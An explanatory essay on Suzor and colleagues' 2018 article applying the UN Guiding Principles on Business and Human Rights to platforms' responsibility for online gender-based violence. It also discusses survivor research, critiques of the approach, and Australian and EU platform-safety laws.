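# Nicolas Suzor and co-authors on platforms' human rights responsibilities for gender-based violence online

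## Gender-based violence online and the UN principles for companies

In *Human Rights by Design*, six researchers in Australia asked what responsibilities social media companies have for gender-based violence online, whose victims are mostly women (Suzor, Dragiewicz and colleagues, 2018). They looked for the answer in a standard for all businesses that the United Nations had endorsed in 2011. The journal *Policy & Internet* published the article online on 29 September 2018 and in print in March 2019, so later works often date it 2019.

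According to the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) staff page *Professor Nicolas Suzor*, Suzor is a law professor there who works on the regulation of the internet, social networks and automated systems. In 2020, after the article came out, Reuters reported that he was among the first members of Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body whose decisions on individual posts bind the company. Among his co-authors, Molly Dragiewicz and Bridget Harris study domestic violence, Jean Burgess studies digital media, and Rosalie Gillett studies abuse on dating apps. Tess Van Geelen has also written with Suzor on how platforms govern their users. The description of the article's contents below is based on its abstract, a law library's summary and later works that discuss it.

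### From public harassment to stalking apps

Gender-based violence online is abuse that targets people because of their gender, or falls mainly on one gender, and is carried out or made worse through digital technology. Suzor and colleagues cover a wide range of it, from social media users harassing women in public life to people stalking their partners with apps built for the purpose.

Online harassment of a politician and stalking through an app have little in common technically. The harassment happens largely in posts that anyone can read, and a platform can deal with those through content moderation, which means deciding which posts and accounts to remove, restrict, label or leave up. A stalking app runs on one person's phone and sends information to one other person without producing a post, so the company able to act may be an app developer or a phone network. Suzor and colleagues therefore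 address telecommunications companies as well as digital media platforms.

LEAF (2021), the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund in Canada, lists several forms of gender-based violence online, including image-based abuse such as deepfakes (convincing fake images or video of a real person), sextortion (threats to release sexual images unless the victim complies), online mobbing and stalking. According to LEAF, women most often respond by going online less, avoiding certain platforms or conversations, or keeping their views to themselves. The abuse therefore affects more than their right to physical safety, because it also pushes them out of public debate.

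Nobody knows how common online gender-based violence is. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Platform Design and the Risk of Online Violence Against Women and Girls* gives no exact worldwide figure and describes the problem as chronically underreported because women and girls get too little support in identifying, documenting and reporting it. The department cites research suggesting that 85% of women and girls have witnessed such violence, but that figure includes bystanders, so it doesn't measure how many have suffered it themselves.

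### Technology-facilitated coercive control

Six months before the article appeared, *Technology facilitated coercive control* (Dragiewicz, Burgess and colleagues, 2018) proposed that term for the use of phones, accounts, apps and platforms as part of a pattern of abuse against an intimate partner. Suzor and Harris were two of the paper's seven authors. *Digital media and domestic violence in Australia* (Salter, Dragiewicz and colleagues, 2021) classes this abuse as a form of gender-based violence.

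The word "pattern" is important in the definition because texting a partner many times a day, or checking where they are, can be harmless in one couple and frightening in another, depending on their history. A moderator who sees only a single message may be unable to tell whether it is harmless.

The year after the article, *Domestic violence and communication technology* (Dragiewicz, Harris and colleagues, 2019) provided detailed evidence of how this works. The researchers interviewed twenty women in Queensland and New South Wales. Nineteen had suffered abuse from a current or former partner, and one from a brother. The researchers also held three online focus groups with ten domestic violence workers from rural, regional and remote areas. Women's legal and health services recruited the interviewees, because contacting survivors by phone or online could have put them at risk.

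Most of the abuse took no special skill. The women described partners who guessed passwords, demanded to see phones, or had set up the devices. One woman, whom the researchers call Sarah, recalled that her ex offered her a profile on his computer on their first date and watched her type in her password. Later he gave her his old Apple devices, set up accounts for her and her mother, and could read their messages to each other. In what the researchers call an intimate threat model, the attacker is someone with whom the victim has willingly shared things, who can guess the answers to her security questions and pick up her phone. Passwords and security questions that keep out strangers do little against such a person.

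The researchers sorted what they heard into intrusion, surveillance and identity crime. Every woman described repeated texts and calls, and one reported 73 calls in a single day. Surveillance included reading messages through a shared cloud account and, in one case, a year of tracking through the woman's own phone. Identity crime covered account takeovers and fake profiles. Isabella's case is the most relevant to platforms. Whenever she blocked her former partner, he deleted his account, which removed his email address from the platform's system. He then opened a new account and wrote to her again, so blocking him failed to protect her even though the block worked as designed each time.

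Twelve of the nineteen women with abusive partners knew of abuse through technology during the relationship, and all twelve said it increased at separation. For the other seven, it began at separation. Fourteen of the interviewees had children, and thirteen of those reported abuse while parenting after separation. Often, the father used calls with the children to find out where their mother was.

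Going offline could make the abuse worse. Sarah kept a phone that she believed her ex was monitoring, since she feared he would turn up in person if it went silent. When Catalina blocked her ex's calls and texts, he began appearing at her work and then came to her house. Survivors who report abuse to police or support services are still told to give up the technology, and Dragiewicz and colleagues warn that this advice can put survivors and their families in more danger. They recommend regulation instead, including a requirement of "safety by design" that would make it harder to use trackers, recording devices and apps without the target's knowledge. They also think platforms should have to tell survivors what they did about a complaint and offer an appeal.

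The sample is small and not random. The women had all been in touch with specialist services, so their cases tend to be serious, and the researchers caution against treating their counts as rates or assuming the same dynamics where the victim is a man. They instead cite a nationally representative American survey of 2,810 people aged 15 and over, in which 12% of those who had ever been in a romantic relationship reported digital abuse by a partner. The interviews are much better evidence of how the abuse works than of how often it happens. The interviews also come from cities. In *Spaceless violence*, Harris and Woodlock (2022) later studied isolated women in regional, rural and remote areas and concluded that place still affects the risks, even though the abuse can reach a victim anywhere.

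### What the Guiding Principles ask of states and companies

Suzor and colleagues turned to a UN standard, the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011; United Nations, 2011). Ruggie presented the principles to the UN Human Rights Council in 2011, after six years as the Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, and the Council endorsed them that June. The document contains 31 principles, each with a commentary, in three parts.

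The first part concerns states, which must protect people within their territory from human rights abuse by third parties, including companies, through policy, legislation, regulation and the courts. A state may breach international law if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress such abuse, but it is not responsible for every abuse a third party commits.

Second, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. They should avoid infringing people's rights and address the harms in which they are involved. This responsibility applies whether or not the state meets its own obligations, and it goes beyond obeying national law. A platform with users in a hundred countries should therefore meet the same baseline in all of them, even where the local law on stalking is weak.

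The rights in question are, at a minimum, those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two covenants that give it legal form, plus core labour rights. They include privacy, personal security and freedom of expression, so the person whose post a platform removes has rights at stake, as does the person the post attacks. Interest in applying these rights to platforms was already growing among people concerned with freedom of expression. Sander recounts in *Freedom of Expression in the Age of Online Platforms* that in April 2018 David Kaye, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, urged platforms to recognise human rights law as the global standard for speech on their services. Suzor and colleagues applied the same body of law to gender-based violence online.

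The third part of the principles is access to remedy. States must make sure that people harmed by a business can get effective redress through courts or other bodies. Companies should also set up or join grievance mechanisms that those people can use directly, without going to court first. A platform's form for reporting abuse is a plausible example. Among other things, the principles say that people should know such a mechanism exists, that it should have a clear procedure with a rough timetable, and that whoever runs it should keep the parties informed, a test that a form would fail if it never brought a reply.

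### Causing, contributing and being linked

What a company should do depends on its part in the harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop. If it contributes to harm that someone else causes, it should stop contributing and use its leverage (its ability to change the wrongdoer's conduct) to reduce any remaining harm. In both cases, it should also provide a remedy or cooperate in one.

A company that neither caused nor contributed to a harm may still be directly linked to it if a business relationship connects the harm to the company's products or services. The company should then try to prevent or reduce the harm. The appropriate action depends on how much leverage it has, how crucial the relationship is to it, how severe the abuse is, and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people. The company is not required to provide a remedy, though it may choose to help with one.

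Ruggie wrote with suppliers, contractors and security forces in mind more than social networks, and the line between contributing to a harm and only being linked to it is harder to draw for platforms. A firm that sells an app for secretly tracking a partner is at least contributing to what its customers do with it. A social network doesn't write the threats a man posts there against his former wife, but a company's "activities" under the principles include omissions. A network that knows blocked users come straight back through new accounts, and does nothing, has therefore arguably begun to contribute. It is also unclear whether an ordinary user counts as a business relationship, a term that the United Nations commentary says includes relationships with business partners, entities in a company's value chain and other entities linked to its operations. The distinction matters in practice because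 a company that contributes to a harm should help to repair it, while a company only linked to the harm need not.

Companies are supposed to work out their position through human rights due diligence, a continuing process with four steps:

1. Assess the actual and possible effects of the business on people's rights, with expert help and in consultation with the groups it may affect.
2. Act on the findings, which includes giving someone in the company the responsibility, the authority and a budget.
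3. Track whether the response works, using feedback from the people affected and, where relevant, data broken down by gender.
4. Communicate the results to outsiders, in formal reports where the risk of severe harm is high.

Due diligence under the UN principles has to cover harm the company could do to other people, whereas ordinary corporate risk management is concerned with harm to the company. The commentary mentions the different risks that women and men may face. A company should begin due diligence as early as possible in developing a new activity and repeat it before major decisions such as a product launch or a change of policy. Before releasing a location-sharing feature, for example, a messaging service would need to ask how a violent ex-partner might use it.

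No company can fix everything at once, so under the UN principles it should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to undo. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and "irremediable character" (whether anyone can put the victim back where she was). The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide on its own. Publishing the address of one woman in hiding affects few people, but nobody can make her abuser forget it, and she may have to move again. A company might reasonably deal with that before a thousand crude insults. Small firms may use simpler procedures, but they are not exempt, and where their effects are severe they need measures to match. That would apply to a tiny developer of stalking software.

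The UN principles are not legally binding on companies. They create no new obligations under international law, and their commentary distinguishes the responsibility to respect human rights from legal liability, which remains mostly a matter for national law. If a platform ignores the principles, the same conduct may still break a national law on privacy or harassment. Careful due diligence may help a company defend itself in court but does not guarantee immunity. The principles also call on states to enforce laws that require companies to respect human rights, periodically check whether those laws are adequate, and combine mandatory measures with voluntary ones.

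## The article's case for preventing abuse through design

The UN principles apply to every business, so they don't explain why social media companies in particular should deal with gender-based violence, a problem that most people would first take to the police. Suzor and colleagues make that case in four premises and a conclusion:

1. No single state can deal with gender-based violence online, and legal means alone can't deal with it satisfactorily.
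2. The normalisation of misogyny and abuse online both reflects systemic inequalities and reinforces them.
3. Technology companies govern the networks where the abuse happens, so preventing it will take action by them.
4. International human rights instruments make it possible to state those companies' responsibilities more precisely.
5. Companies should therefore reduce the harm that people do over their services, and ensure that their own systems don't reproduce gendered inequality.

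The phrase "human rights by design" in the article's title means considering human rights while engineers are building a system, as well as when complaints about it arrive.

### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is partly about jurisdictional problems, which Suzor and colleagues discuss both within states and between them. A harasser, his target and the company may be in three different countries. Borders matter less when an abuser lives in the same city as his former partner, because one court may have power over both. A state can also regulate a foreign company that has users on its territory. The premise therefore shows only that states need help, not that they can do little.

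The other part of the case is that law has limits. LEAF also gives law an "important but ultimately limited role", and warns against letting it make people complacent about other remedies. But LEAF wrote this while recommending rules on platforms' legal liability, so someone can accept that law is limited and still want binding law.

Partner abuse gives a more specific reason to doubt that law is enough. Harris, Dragiewicz and Woodlock, in *Submission on Online Safety Legislative Reform*, told the Australian government that no generic list of behaviours could capture it completely. An abuser may call at a particular hour, or use a particular word, because of what it means to one woman. On a video call he may ask his child for a tour of the new house, and so learn where its entrances are and how secure it is. No legislator could sensibly ban that question. Platforms face the same difficulty,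 and a moderator usually knows less about a couple than a court that has heard evidence from both. But a company can change the feature the abuser relies on. For example, a video service could let a parent lock a blurred background on a child's account, without deciding whether any particular call was abusive.

There is stronger evidence for the second premise's claim that online abuse reflects inequality than for its claim that abuse reinforces inequality. According to Harris and colleagues, men are mostly attacked for their ideas or behaviour, whereas abuse of women is more extensive, is often sustained, and openly refers to their sex and threatens their bodies. LGBTIQ people also experience higher rates of abuse. Slachmuijlder and Bonilla (2025), in *Prevention by Design*, cite an Economist Intelligence Unit figure that 38% of women worldwide report having experienced some form of online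 violence. This high figure is consistent with abuse having become normal, but it can't show that abuse makes people more accepting of inequality elsewhere. The best support for the claim that abuse reinforces inequality is the evidence that women withdraw from public debate.

The second premise widens what the conclusion requires, though it doesn't help decide who should act. Suzor and colleagues want companies to look at the effects of the whole system as well as individual cases. Dealing with each case would be enough if online abuse were only a series of private wrongs. But a rule that treats everyone alike can have unequal effects. If moderators judge every message separately, someone who receives four hundred mildly insulting messages in a day gets no help, because no single message breaks a rule. If most people in that position are women, the rule reproduces a gendered inequality even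 though it never mentions gender.

The argument depends most on its third premise, because if companies only carried messages, as a postal service carries letters, the first two premises would describe a serious problem that wasn't really theirs. In *Lawless*, a 2019 book on the power of internet companies, Suzor explains that these companies govern people through design, which shapes what users can do, through algorithms, which sort what they see, and through policies on what they may post. In the book's chapter on harassment, *The Internet's Abuse Problem*, Suzor (2019) writes that the rules and technical design of social spaces online have allowed hatred to flourish, and that real change will require companies to rethink core assumptions built into their services. One such assumption might be that any user may contact any other until the recipient objects.

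It is less clear how much of the abuse is due to design. DSIT, the British technology department, commissioned its study of the subject in late 2022 because the role of platform design was still poorly understood. Companies also differ in what they control. A phone company can keep a customer's new number off a bill that her husband reads, but it can't stop him from guessing the password to her email.

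Power over a network also does not make a company responsible for everything that happens there. Under the UN principles, responsibility depends on whether the company caused the harm, contributed to it or is directly linked to it. The fourth premise is supposed to make companies' responsibilities more precise, but it therefore also helps to establish that those responsibilities exist.

The resulting responsibilities are more precise than a company's promise to "do more" about abuse, which nobody could check. An outsider can ask a company for evidence of each step of its due diligence. But the UN principles don't specify whether location sharing should be off by default, or how many hours a report of stalking may wait, so someone still has to work out these details for each product. In *Lawless*, Suzor values human rights mainly as a common language for agreeing on what to expect from companies,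 and accepts that these rights don't enforce themselves.

The article also concludes that companies should "ensure" that their systems don't reproduce gendered inequality. This is demanding because it requires a result, whereas due diligence is a process. A company could assess a feature carefully, consult women's organisations, fix the problems found and still release something that abusers learned to exploit. It is more reasonable to read the conclusion to mean that a company fails in its responsibility if it doesn't look for problems, or if it learns of one and leaves the feature unchanged.

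### Recommendations for companies and governments

Suzor and colleagues describe their recommendations as initial. They don't expect companies to work alone, and propose that governments, civil society and telecommunications providers collaborate on more research and experimentation, and on domestic laws and international agreements. The aim is to establish infrastructure, policies, procedures and "socio-technical affordances" that tackle gender-based violence. An affordance is something a technology makes easy for its users, such as forwarding a photograph to two hundred people or hiding their location.

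That list includes laws, so the article is not a call for companies to regulate themselves in place of the state. It also includes research and experimentation, which were needed because people knew little about which design features make abuse worse. A platform could, for instance, test a limit on messages from new accounts and ask people who had been receiving abuse whether the abuse decreased.

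*Lawless* gives more detailed advice, although it concerns the governance of platforms in general. Suzor wants companies to hire human rights lawyers and give them the power to review technical features and business practices. He also wants companies to explain their decisions better, work more closely with civil society and try out independent review and appeals. The proposal to hire lawyers is the most relevant to design, since they can review technical features before a product reaches its users.

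### Changing a feature and removing a post

A duty to remove posts applies after someone has published a post and someone else has reported it or a system has detected it. The company then decides whether the post breaks a rule. A duty over design applies earlier, before anyone has misused a feature. The company has to ask what the feature will make easier, who is likely to use it against whom, and whether a different version would do less damage.

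The two duties also cover different abuse. Removal does nothing about a man who tracks his wife's movements through a shared account, because there is no post to remove. It does little for a woman whose former partner returns under a new name each time she blocks him. He would find returning harder if the platform kept some record of a blocked account after its owner deleted it. But the platform would then hold data about people who have left the service, most of whom have abused nobody, and this would reduce their privacy. Human rights standards are useful here because they require the company to consider that loss of privacy as well as the woman's safety.

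Design duties can restrict speech less than removal duties. Companies that face penalties for leaving up abusive posts have a reason to delete doubtful ones, but limiting how many strangers a new account can message doesn't remove anyone's opinions. The limit does affect everyone who opens an account, including a survivor who needs a new one to get away from someone. A bad design decision can affect millions of users who never learn about it, whereas the harm from a bad removal decision is limited to the people involved with one post.

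Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has since made a similar argument for prevention. In Women's Agenda's *Deepfakes, doxxing, death threats*, its head contrasts tools that remedy harm "after the damage has been done" with safety by design. In the foreword to eSafety's *Safety by Design technology facilitated gender based violence industry guide* (2024), the commissioner complains that too many design choices still fail to consider the safety and human rights of women, girls and diverse communities.

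### A worked example: one intimate image

The following hypothetical case and its analysis do not come from Suzor and colleagues. A man posts an intimate image of his former partner on a large social network without her consent. The network hosts the image, its recommendation system shows it to other users, and the woman reports it.

The man who uploads the image causes the harm. The network is directly linked to that harm through its service, at least if an ordinary user counts as a business relationship. Whether the network also contributes to the harm depends on what it already knew. A new company that has never encountered the problem is in a different position from one that has received thousands of reports about it and left its upload tool unchanged.

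The obvious design change at this stage is to check images before publication. The network could compare each upload with digital fingerprints of images that victims have already reported. It could also let a woman who has received a threat submit a fingerprint in advance, computed on her own phone so that the image never leaves it. Many people might use that option. Slachmuijlder and Bonilla cite a 2024 Snapchat report in which nearly one in four users across six countries had been victims of sextortion. The check would still miss images that nobody had reported or registered, and its effectiveness would depend on how accurately the system matched altered copies.

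Next, the recommendation system starts promoting the image. Perhaps people are stopping to look at it, so the system shows it to the man's contacts, some of whom are the woman's colleagues. He didn't choose this audience when he published the image. The network has now contributed to the harm, and has arguably caused the additional exposure by itself. It should therefore stop recommending the image, use its leverage over the man and help to provide a remedy.

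The network could change the system so that it never recommends a sexual image until the person shown has confirmed consent. A weaker version would stop recommending any image as soon as someone reported it as intimate, and resume if a moderator rejected the report. Either version would reduce the reach of some lawful pictures, and malicious users could file false reports to suppress them. But a temporary loss of reach is much easier to reverse than the exposure of an intimate image to someone's colleagues.

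Finally, suppose the woman's report waits four days in a queue with complaints about spam. The man is still responsible for publishing the image, but the network now knows about it and could take it down, so its delay contributes to every further viewing. If the network then sends him a notice that reveals who reported him, and he threatens her, it has contributed to a second harm through a fault in its procedure.

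A platform could give intimate images a separate reporting route, hide a reported image until someone has reviewed it, and keep the reporter's name from the uploader. It should also look for copies and tell the woman pictured what it has done. Deleting the image instantly might destroy evidence she needs for the police, so the platform should keep a sealed copy for a limited time if she asks. The uploader should be able to appeal, because some reports will be mistaken. The UN principles justify reviewing these reports before most others, because nobody can recover every copy that viewers have saved.

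Many companies already do some of this work. *Governing Image-Based Sexual Abuse* examines the policies, tools and practices that platforms use to prevent and respond to such images, and how governments and intergovernmental bodies regulate platforms. A policy against intimate images would eventually have led to this one being removed, but it would not have changed the recommendation system, which in this example caused much of the harm before anyone read the report.

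### Limits on company power and the 2020 submission on AI

A company that takes on these tasks gains power over its users, because it decides whose account looks suspicious, which images to hold back and whose report to believe. Suzor calls the way companies now use such power "lawless", because they have wide discretion, offer little due process and often leave people unsure why a decision went against them. In the article, he and his co-authors ask companies to intervene more against abuse, while *Lawless* is largely about how to limit and supervise their interventions. The two aims are compatible if a platform gives reasons for its decisions and lets people challenge them. Suzor thinks it would be disastrous to hold platforms to every standard that applies to a state, and he also urges resistance to governments that restrict online freedoms without justification.

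In April 2020 Suzor and four QUT colleagues who had not worked on the article addressed similar questions about automated decisions. They were responding to the Australian Human Rights Commission's discussion paper on human rights and technology. In *DMRC Submission to Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper*, Suzor, Burdon and colleagues (2020) broadly supported the Commission's proposals but asked for more in several places. They wanted every public deployment of an AI decision-making tool to require a human rights impact assessment, which examines a system's likely effects on people's rights. Ideally, private organisations would also have to complete one for high-risk systems.

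Their example of what an assessment might prevent was the "online compliance system" of Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, which used automation to pursue people for supposed overpayments. They said in the submission that officials could have foreseen and addressed the system's severe effects before deploying it. For private companies, they suggested starting from the disclosure rules in Australia's modern slavery legislation.

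Suzor and colleagues thought the Commission's proposed right to an explanation did not go far enough for private companies. They argued that public and private decision-makers should have to give reasons to anyone whose legal or other substantial interests are affected by an AI-informed decision, and provide an effective way to correct errors. They also supported a presumption that whoever deploys such a system is legally liable for its use, which the deployer could rebut with evidence. For high-stakes decisions, they pointed to a Canadian directive that requires human intervention.

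The submission is about automated decisions in general and does not mention gender-based violence. It comes closest to the subject when it supports a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy. Two of the court cases it cites, *Giller v Procopets* and *Wilson v Ferguson*, arose after men shared intimate recordings or images of their former partners, and the courts in both cases had to rely on the older law of breach of confidence.

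Its proposals would still cover parts of the hypothetical case. An impact assessment before launch might have examined what the recommendation system would do when the most compelling image of the day was one that the person in it never agreed to share. If software had rejected the woman's report, a right to reasons and correction would have let her challenge the result, but only after people had seen the image. It is less clear whether recommending a picture counts as a "decision". The Commission's definition required a decision to have a significant effect, and the submission asked the Commission to clarify, with examples, which private uses of AI that would include.

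## Whether human rights standards are enough without binding law

A social network could ignore every recommendation in *Human Rights by Design* without penalty, because the UN principles don't bind companies. Some critics therefore want laws that give platforms an enforceable duty. Others doubt that human rights are the right basis for governing platforms, in which case enforcing them wouldn't solve the problem. While this debate continues, Australia's Parliament passed a duty of care for online services in November 2026, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users.

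### The case for legal duties

In LEAF's report on platform liability, technology and human rights lawyer Cynthia Khoo (2021) makes 14 recommendations to Canada's federal government. At the time, Canada had no law dealing specifically with platforms' liability for gender-based violence.

One reason for a law is that platforms dependent on advertising need to keep users engaged, which Khoo argues favours outrageous material. Another is the companies' record. Twitter was quick to suspend targets of abuse while often ignoring the abusers, and Facebook left up pages that glorified partner violence while removing pictures of women breastfeeding.

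Khoo also draws on Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which required large social networks to remove illegal posts quickly. The law seems mainly to have made companies enforce their own existing rules more strictly. Researchers didn't find the surge in wrongful deletions that critics had feared, but the data were too poor to establish whether hate speech fell. The German experience therefore suggests that companies had been doing less than they could, but it doesn't show that a legal duty reduces abuse.

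Khoo's central proposal is a regulator that deals only with gender-based violence and related abuse of marginalised groups. Victims could go to it without first using the platform's complaints process, and it could issue binding orders backed by penalties. Both the complainant and the person who wrote the post could appeal against a platform's decision. The regulator could not involve the police without the victim's express consent, since some victims would otherwise stay away. Khoo also wants victims to be able to get intimate images taken down without a court order, because the damage would be done before a court ruled.

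Khoo would treat sites that exist mainly to host such abuse more harshly than general social networks. Khoo bases this on a provision in Canadian copyright law that makes a service liable for "enabling" infringement. A site built for sharing intimate images without consent could be liable as if it had published them itself. Khoo also suggests a separate form of liability for cases in which no individual user has broken the law but users' posts together do systemic harm.

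This is still a human rights approach, and Khoo calls it one in the first recommendation. But its main source is Canadian constitutional law, under which the right to equality can justify proportionate limits on expression. Khoo's recommendations are also narrower in scope, since they leave out internet service providers, while Suzor and colleagues address telecommunications companies as well as platforms.

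In *Rights-First*, written for the Human Rights Law Centre, a legal advocacy group, Mejia-Canales (2024) proposed that Australia impose a statutory duty of care on platforms. Platforms would have to uphold users' fundamental rights, assess the risks of their products, reduce those risks and let third parties test the results. Mejia-Canales would give courts an oversight role and limit the role of removal powers, because material that a regulator orders removed tends to reappear elsewhere.

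Part of his evidence against self-regulation comes from Australian supermarkets. A voluntary code covered how large chains treated their suppliers, but a Treasury review found it ineffective because the chains were so much more powerful. The government then introduced a mandatory code. The comparison is fair because a user who reports a threat has even less bargaining power than a supplier, but it shows only that voluntary rules fail when power is this unequal, not that any particular law would work.

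Suzor and colleagues can accept most of this, since their own recommendations include domestic laws. Their best reply, reconstructed here from the article's premises, is that legislators need a standard before they can write a duty into law, and that national laws will always leave some people out. An Australian regulator can fine a company for failing Australians, but a woman in a country with no such law, and the journalists and campaigners who take up her case, can still appeal to the UN principles. This is a good argument for keeping the standards once laws exist, but a poor one for relying on them alone, because her appeal succeeds only if the company cares about the publicity.

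### Griffin's structural objection

In *Rethinking Rights in Social Media Governance* (2023), the legal scholar Rachel Griffin argues that human rights are unsuitable as the main framework for social media because they protect individuals and so fail to address collective and structural problems. If that is right, a statute based on human rights has the same defect as a voluntary code based on them.

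Suppose a network starts promoting posts that attract many replies, and insults aimed at women who discuss politics rise by a tenth, or a few more for each woman. None of them could easily show that the change violated her rights, but thousands of them post slightly less often, and readers miss opinions they would otherwise have seen. An assessment of whether the company infringed any individual's rights would find many small effects and perhaps no violation. The remedy might be to change how the company earns its money, which individual complaints don't usually achieve.

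Suzor and colleagues share Griffin's concern about systemic inequality but disagree with Griffin about whether human rights can address it.

A defender of human rights standards could reply that the right to equality covers how rules affect groups as well as individuals. Human rights due diligence also doesn't depend on a complaint. In the example, the network could have compared abuse of men and women before and after the change, found the increase and reversed the change. Under the UN principles, severity depends partly on how many people are affected, so a small harm to thousands of women can count as severe.

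That reply deals with the claim that human rights can't account for group harms, but it deals less well with the causes of those harms. A company doing due diligence still decides how much engagement it will give up to reduce abuse, and the UN principles don't require it to abandon advertising. Griffin's objection is therefore strongest against using human rights to reform how platforms rank and promote speech. It is much weaker when a man is tracking his former wife, because she is an identifiable person and her rights to privacy and safety describe the wrong quite well.

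### Sander and ARTICLE 19 on the limits of the approach

In *Freedom of Expression in the Age of Online Platforms*, Barrie Sander argues that human rights law is a valuable guide to content moderation because it gives companies and their critics a shared vocabulary and a structured way to judge restrictions on speech. A platform that removes a post should be able to point to a clear rule and a legitimate aim, and explain why a milder measure would not have been enough. It should also be open about its decisions and let users contest them.

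Sander also cautions that human rights law developed mainly to restrain states, and that its general terms need a good deal of interpretation before a company can apply them to millions of posts. Two moderators could both consider whether a response was proportionate and still disagree about suspending an abusive account. Sander's more serious worry is that companies will use the language of human rights to make minor reforms look sufficient while leaving the larger system unchanged.

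The independent review that Suzor recommends in *Lawless* would be part of an answer to the objection that companies can use human rights language as cover. The rest of the answer has to be inferred. Critics could judge a company by results, such as how often blocked users manage to contact the people who blocked them, rather than by its statements about human rights. But outsiders would need the company's data, and a company using that language as cover would have good reason to refuse. This is one of the better arguments for a law, because a legislature can require audits and give researchers access.

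ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, has tried to reconcile it with protection from gendered harassment. Its work on abuse of women journalists treats harassment as a threat to free expression, since women who fear abuse may stop publishing. ARTICLE 19 wants platforms to act against such abuse, but under clear rules that meet international standards on speech and do not treat offensive speech as harassment just because someone dislikes it. It also wants human review and a way to appeal.

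This works well when one man repeatedly threatens a reporter. It is harder to apply when many strangers send her rude but lawful messages, since removing them all would punish people who each did little wrong. The article's emphasis on design suggests a reply, though this too is a reconstruction. The platform could let her close her inbox to strangers for a week without deleting anyone's post. That would spare her the messages but would not stop strangers from discussing her in public, so some conflict between the two rights remains.

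### Australia's guide and its new duty of care

Australia moved from guidance to law in two years. The eSafety Commissioner's 2024 guide asks companies to build protection from gender-based violence into their products, following the regulator's three Safety by Design principles. Under these principles, companies should take responsibility for safety instead of leaving it to users, give users control over their own experience, and be transparent and accountable. For instance, a messaging service might publish what it had done about the risks of a new feature. Ignoring the guide does not itself break the law.

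An independent review of Australia's online safety law had meanwhile reached a conclusion close to Khoo's. According to the Australian Government's *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*, the review found that removing harmful material, setting unenforceable expectations and relying on industry codes were no longer enough. It recommended an overarching duty of care with due diligence obligations.

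Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Bill on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* that the duty takes effect in a year. The opposition leader has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

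The new law requires services to take "appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment" (quoted in Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*, 2026). Smalley's *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026) reports that they must also protect Australians from threats of violence and rape, and write a risk assessment every year. The maximum penalty is A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue.

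How a law defines safety matters a great deal for women. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a draft published in September, protected everyone from a list of "seriously harmful material and conduct", including explicit rape threats and material that encourages sexual violence. By mid-November, according to The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026), the bill's lists also covered deepfake nudes and revenge porn. But the draft protected only children from harms associated with design features. A rape threat sent to an adult was clearly covered, but a partner's constant, polite messages would be harder to fit into such a list.

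The draft's scope, however, was close to the article's. It covered internet carriage services and app stores as well as social media, so a regulator could ask what a store does about apps for secretly tracking a partner. It also let eSafety order a search engine to stop linking to an intimate image, normally within 24 hours, if eSafety had already issued a removal notice for the image.

The University of Technology Sydney's criticism of the September draft (UTS 2026) supports the Human Rights Law Centre's position. Because the draft defined safety as protection from harmful content and conduct, the duty was unlikely in practice to cover risks to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. A company could then satisfy the duty by reducing abuse in a way that silenced many lawful users. Due diligence under the UN principles would require it to consider both the abuse and the silencing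 of lawful users.

Other critics think the law already threatens speech. The US ambassador said vaguely defined harms and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful posts. Legislators had tried to limit that risk before the final vote. The Point reports that they removed the minister's power to add to the lists of harmful material by regulation, and excluded journalism, academic research and some other material from what platforms must suppress. They kept an open-ended category of material that may cause serious harm to children. The final deal also tightened the definition of content that promotes hatred of women. Communications minister Anika Wells said it was aimed at material pushing violence and harassment at children, not at opinions about feminism.

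The government originally intended the duty of care to work through the regulator, eSafety. In May, the Australian Government's *Digital duty of care for Australia* (2026) said services would not be liable for individual instances of harmful content, though frequent instances could be evidence of a breach. Outside its existing complaint schemes, eSafety would look for systemic failures rather than arbitrate for individuals.

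A deal with the Greens, whose Senate votes the government needed, changed this. Individuals and groups will be able to sue platforms that breach the duty, and Stan reports that an external complaints body will offer a faster route. Taylor (2026), in *Digital duty of care laws*, describes a clearer path to damages for recognised psychological harm. A claimant will still have to show that the platform breached its duty. If the May principle holds, one missed abusive post won't be enough, and the claimant may need evidence about the platform's systems that only the company has.

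### The EU's duty to assess gender-based violence

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 is closer than Australia's law to what Suzor and colleagues asked for. Articles 34 and 35 apply to very large platforms and search engines, defined as those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 34 lists negative effects on fundamental rights as one type of risk and includes gender-based violence in another. The assessments must cover the companies' recommendation and moderation systems, among other things.

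Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, with particular attention to the measures' own effects on fundamental rights. This makes much of human rights due diligence compulsory, including the pre-launch assessment that human rights by design depends on. Mejia-Canales recommends the European law as a model for Australia and points to its independent audits, access for researchers and fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

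The size threshold leaves a serious gap in protection against partner abuse. A developer whose tracking app has 20,000 customers doesn't have to assess systemic risks under these articles, however dangerous the app is. The UN principles apply to that developer, but nobody can enforce them.

### Who enforces, by what standard, with what remedy

Isabella's former partner, for example, opened a new account each time she blocked him. Because the UN principles are not binding, if the platform ignores them and leaves its blocking tool as it is, she depends on other laws or on public pressure.

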